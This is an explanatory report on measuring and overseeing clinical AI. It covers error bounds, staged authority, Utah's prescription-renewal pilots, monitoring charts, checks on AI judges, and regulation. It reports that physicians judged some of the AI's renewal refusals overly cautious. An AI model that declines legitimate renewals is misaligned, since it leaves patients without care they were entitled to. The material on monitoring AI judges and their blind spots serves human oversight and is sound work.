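If a tool makes serious errors at a rate *p*, the chance that 250 independent cases contain none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx 1.2\%$$

For any large number of clean cases *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
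|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

A service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a year could therefore have a clean record of 250 cases and still make about 120 serious errors a year. For a hay fever tablet this may not matter much, because few renewal mistakes could be serious. For the blood thinner, the hospital would need about 6,000 clean cases to show that the error rate was below the break-even point.

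A clean record is much weaker evidence about cancer diagnosis if few of the patients had cancer. If 5 of the 250 did and the tool found all five, the upper bound on the share of cancers it misses is 45 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1.2 per cent would take 250 cancers, or about 12,500 patients if 2 per cent have the disease. The hospital should also compare the result with how often its doctors miss cancers, because a tool that misses 1 per cent might still be an improvement.

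These bounds assume that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60 per cent, the bound from 250 clean cases rises from 1.2 to 2.0 per cent. The bounds also apply only to future cases that resemble the reviewed ones.

### Granting authority in stages

Under staged authority, a system starts with few permissions and gains more as evidence accumulates. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose three levels. At first, the system only flags discrepancies for people to investigate. Once it has proved reliable, it may recommend actions, and a person reviews each one. If there is convincing evidence that it behaves safely and stably, it may act by itself on narrowly defined tasks, under continued supervision. A hospital could use the break-even error rate to decide how much evidence to require before each increase in authority.

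Utah is trying a scheme of this kind. In January 2026 a company called Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It listed 192 medicines and three phases of review:

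| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported at the launch that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement did not include this requirement, but Utah later adopted a similar rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the state approves.

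The new rule is better, because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets provide little evidence about blood thinners. But its drug groups may still be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin and the blood thinner apixaban in one class, so if the groups follow that list, most of the 250 renewals in that class could be for aspirin. Utah has removed flecainide from the original list. It was one of the two drugs that increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

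### What Utah has found so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all in the first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, physicians thought it was too cautious 31 per cent of the time.

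The 97 per cent figure is biased upwards because the second physician saw only disputed cases and so could only raise the approval rate. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random sample of the cases on which the clinician and the AI agree, since both may have made the same mistake. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is encouraging but is still a measure of graded quality.

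About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The lack of incidents does not show that the AI would be safe on its own, because a physician authorised every prescription.

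In April, the Utah Medical Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It objected that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient's dose, side effects and other drugs, and that patients who go without this may stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because physicians were still reviewing every decision. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's concern about later phases. The harm the board describes would develop slowly, so a review of individual renewals could easily miss it. Measuring it would require following patients for a year or more and comparing them with patients whose doctors renew their prescriptions.

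Utah's newer agreements are more specific. In the first stage of pilots where AI diagnoses and treats patients, two physicians approve every prescription, according to the Office's published answers. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription. The first such system to prescribe, from Nolla Health, treats acne with creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then at least 10 per cent a month.

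Doctronic's 91 per cent would not meet the newer standard, although renewing a prescription and treating acne are different tasks. If physicians agree with each other only 91 per cent of the time, a company could find it easier to reach a fixed agreement rate of 95 per cent by choosing lenient reviewers than by improving its system. Choosing lenient reviewers would help less with the hard-stop rule, because the right answer is usually clear.

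### Watching for deterioration

Spot checks take longer to find rare errors than common ones. If a service renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 5 per cent, they check 100 a month. If 1 per cent of renewals contain a serious error, the physicians have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one that month. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart helps by adding up small increases that might look like bad luck in any one month:

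$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of errors in month $t$, and $k$ is an allowance between the acceptable number and the number the hospital wants to detect. The hospital investigates when the total $S$ reaches a limit it set beforehand. For example, clinicians might audit 100 random outputs a month, regard 2 errors as acceptable and want to detect a rise to 6. With an allowance of 4 and a limit of 5, the chart might look like this:

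| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 audits | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Running total $S$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The total passes the limit in month 7. A rule that required 8 errors in a single month would have missed the change. With these settings, false alarms are very rare while errors average 2 a month. A rise to 6 takes about three months to detect on average. A lower limit would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

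Risk-adjusted charts also account for how difficult each month's cases were, so a run of complicated patients isn't mistaken for a fault in the tool. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using the charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases. They also cite statisticians who applied a related method to old mortality data, including deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them.

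If an AI judge does most of the monitoring, a change in its scores may come from the judge instead of the system. The hospital can separate these by keeping a fixed set of reference cases and repeating three tests:

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The judge regrades old answers that clinicians have already graded | Its grades change | The judge has changed |
| The system answers old questions again, and clinicians grade the new answers | Quality falls | The system has changed |
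| Clinicians audit fresh cases | Quality falls, but the other two tests are stable | The patients have changed, or people are using the tool differently |

The audits of fresh cases are essential because the judge's scores will not fall if the system starts making errors the judge tends to miss, such as omissions.

### Withdrawing permission

Hospitals should decide in advance which results will lead them to reduce or end their reliance on a tool. Otherwise, people who have come to depend on it will be tempted to explain away each bad result. In Utah's newer pilots, the company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that a hospital also return to the previous version of a tool when clinical performance falls short, even if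 an AI judge's scores have improved.

This works only if the hospital can still do without the tool. A clinic that reduced its staff when the AI took over renewals may have nobody to review them. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that turning off a faulty AI judge can be dangerous if the judge had been blocking unsafe outputs, so the hospital should test the fallback before the system goes live.

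Strict rules can also discourage reporting. A company that would lose permission after a serious event has a reason to classify events as minor. The hospital or regulator therefore needs its own sources of information, such as independent audits and complaints from patients and pharmacists.

### When a new version must start again

A new version can keep the previous version's record if it changes only things that could not affect the advice, such as the colour scheme. If a change could affect the advice, the required evidence depends on the risk. Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blinded comparison on stored cases, followed by a monitored release, for a narrow, low-risk change. They want a prospective test in the clinic for a broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse.

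For simple decisions, a hospital can reuse much of the old record by running the new version on the same cases. If physicians have reviewed 1,250 renewal decisions and the new version makes the same decision in 1,230, they need to examine only the other 20. This works less well when the system interviews patients, because the new version might ask different questions and the old transcripts won't contain the patients' answers to them.

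A version should start again when it has a new underlying model, a new task or a new kind of patient, unless a comparison shows it is at least as safe. Small adjustments can matter too. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some refusals overly cautious. A tuned version would approve cases that the earlier one passed to a physician. The old approvals are no evidence about those cases, which are probably harder, so physicians should review them as a new group.

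### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The condition does not require anyone to measure whether clinicians do the review. The trust signal closest to this condition is a cited source that a clinician can open and check. The exemption was not designed for hospitals that tell their doctors they may skip this review.

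For software that counts as a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the FDA's guidance on these plans calls for a justified reference standard and test data kept separate from development, but sets no validation thresholds for AI judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, which seeks comments and creates no duties, the FDA suggests that manufacturers could benchmark a modified device again. It would also apply the independence requirement for adjudicators to AI adjudicators, and it asks how to evaluate an AI that supervises another.

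Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, developers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, once the rules for such systems apply. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign this work to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An experiment with deliberately wrong advice would be a good way to test whether oversight works, but the Act's article on oversight does not require one.

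Neither the American exemption nor the European oversight duties set a minimum rubric score, calibration error or override rate. Utah's agreements come closer to requiring specific signals. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with its AI and, in later phases, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. But the benchmark schedule in its agreement has no numerical pass marks, and one of the later benchmarks is patient satisfaction, a poor guide to whether a renewal was safe. State and federal law do not ordinarily allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

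### Who answers for a mistake, and who should measure

Suppose a hospital tells its doctors that they may follow a tool's antibiotic recommendations after checking only allergies and kidney function. One doctor does that, the recommendation is wrong for another reason, and the patient is harmed. Blaming only her would be unfair, because the hospital chose what she could leave unchecked. If she had ignored a recorded allergy, the fault would be mainly hers. If the vendor had changed the model without telling the hospital, the vendor would bear much of the responsibility. A court might divide it differently, and a passing trust signal does not by itself protect anyone from a legal claim.

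Utah's arrangements show that a physician can be formally responsible for a prescription without being responsible in practice. A licensed physician's name appears on every AI renewal, patients can still sue, and the company must have malpractice cover or insure itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But in the Doctronic agreement, the state promises not to take certain licensing action against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it means the name on the prescription is little evidence that anyone exercised clinical judgment.

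Vendors are best placed to collect signals because they have the logs and know when the software changes, but they profit from good results. Hospitals know their own patients and can audit accepted outputs, though a small clinic may lack the staff. An outside assessor is more independent and can compare products. Utah has announced a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

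It would be sensible for the vendor to supply complete logs and a history of faults and versions, and for the hospital to set the acceptable error rate and audit its own patients' cases. The outside assessor would then regrade a random sample of cases that the vendor did not select, including cases where the AI and the vendor's physicians agreed.
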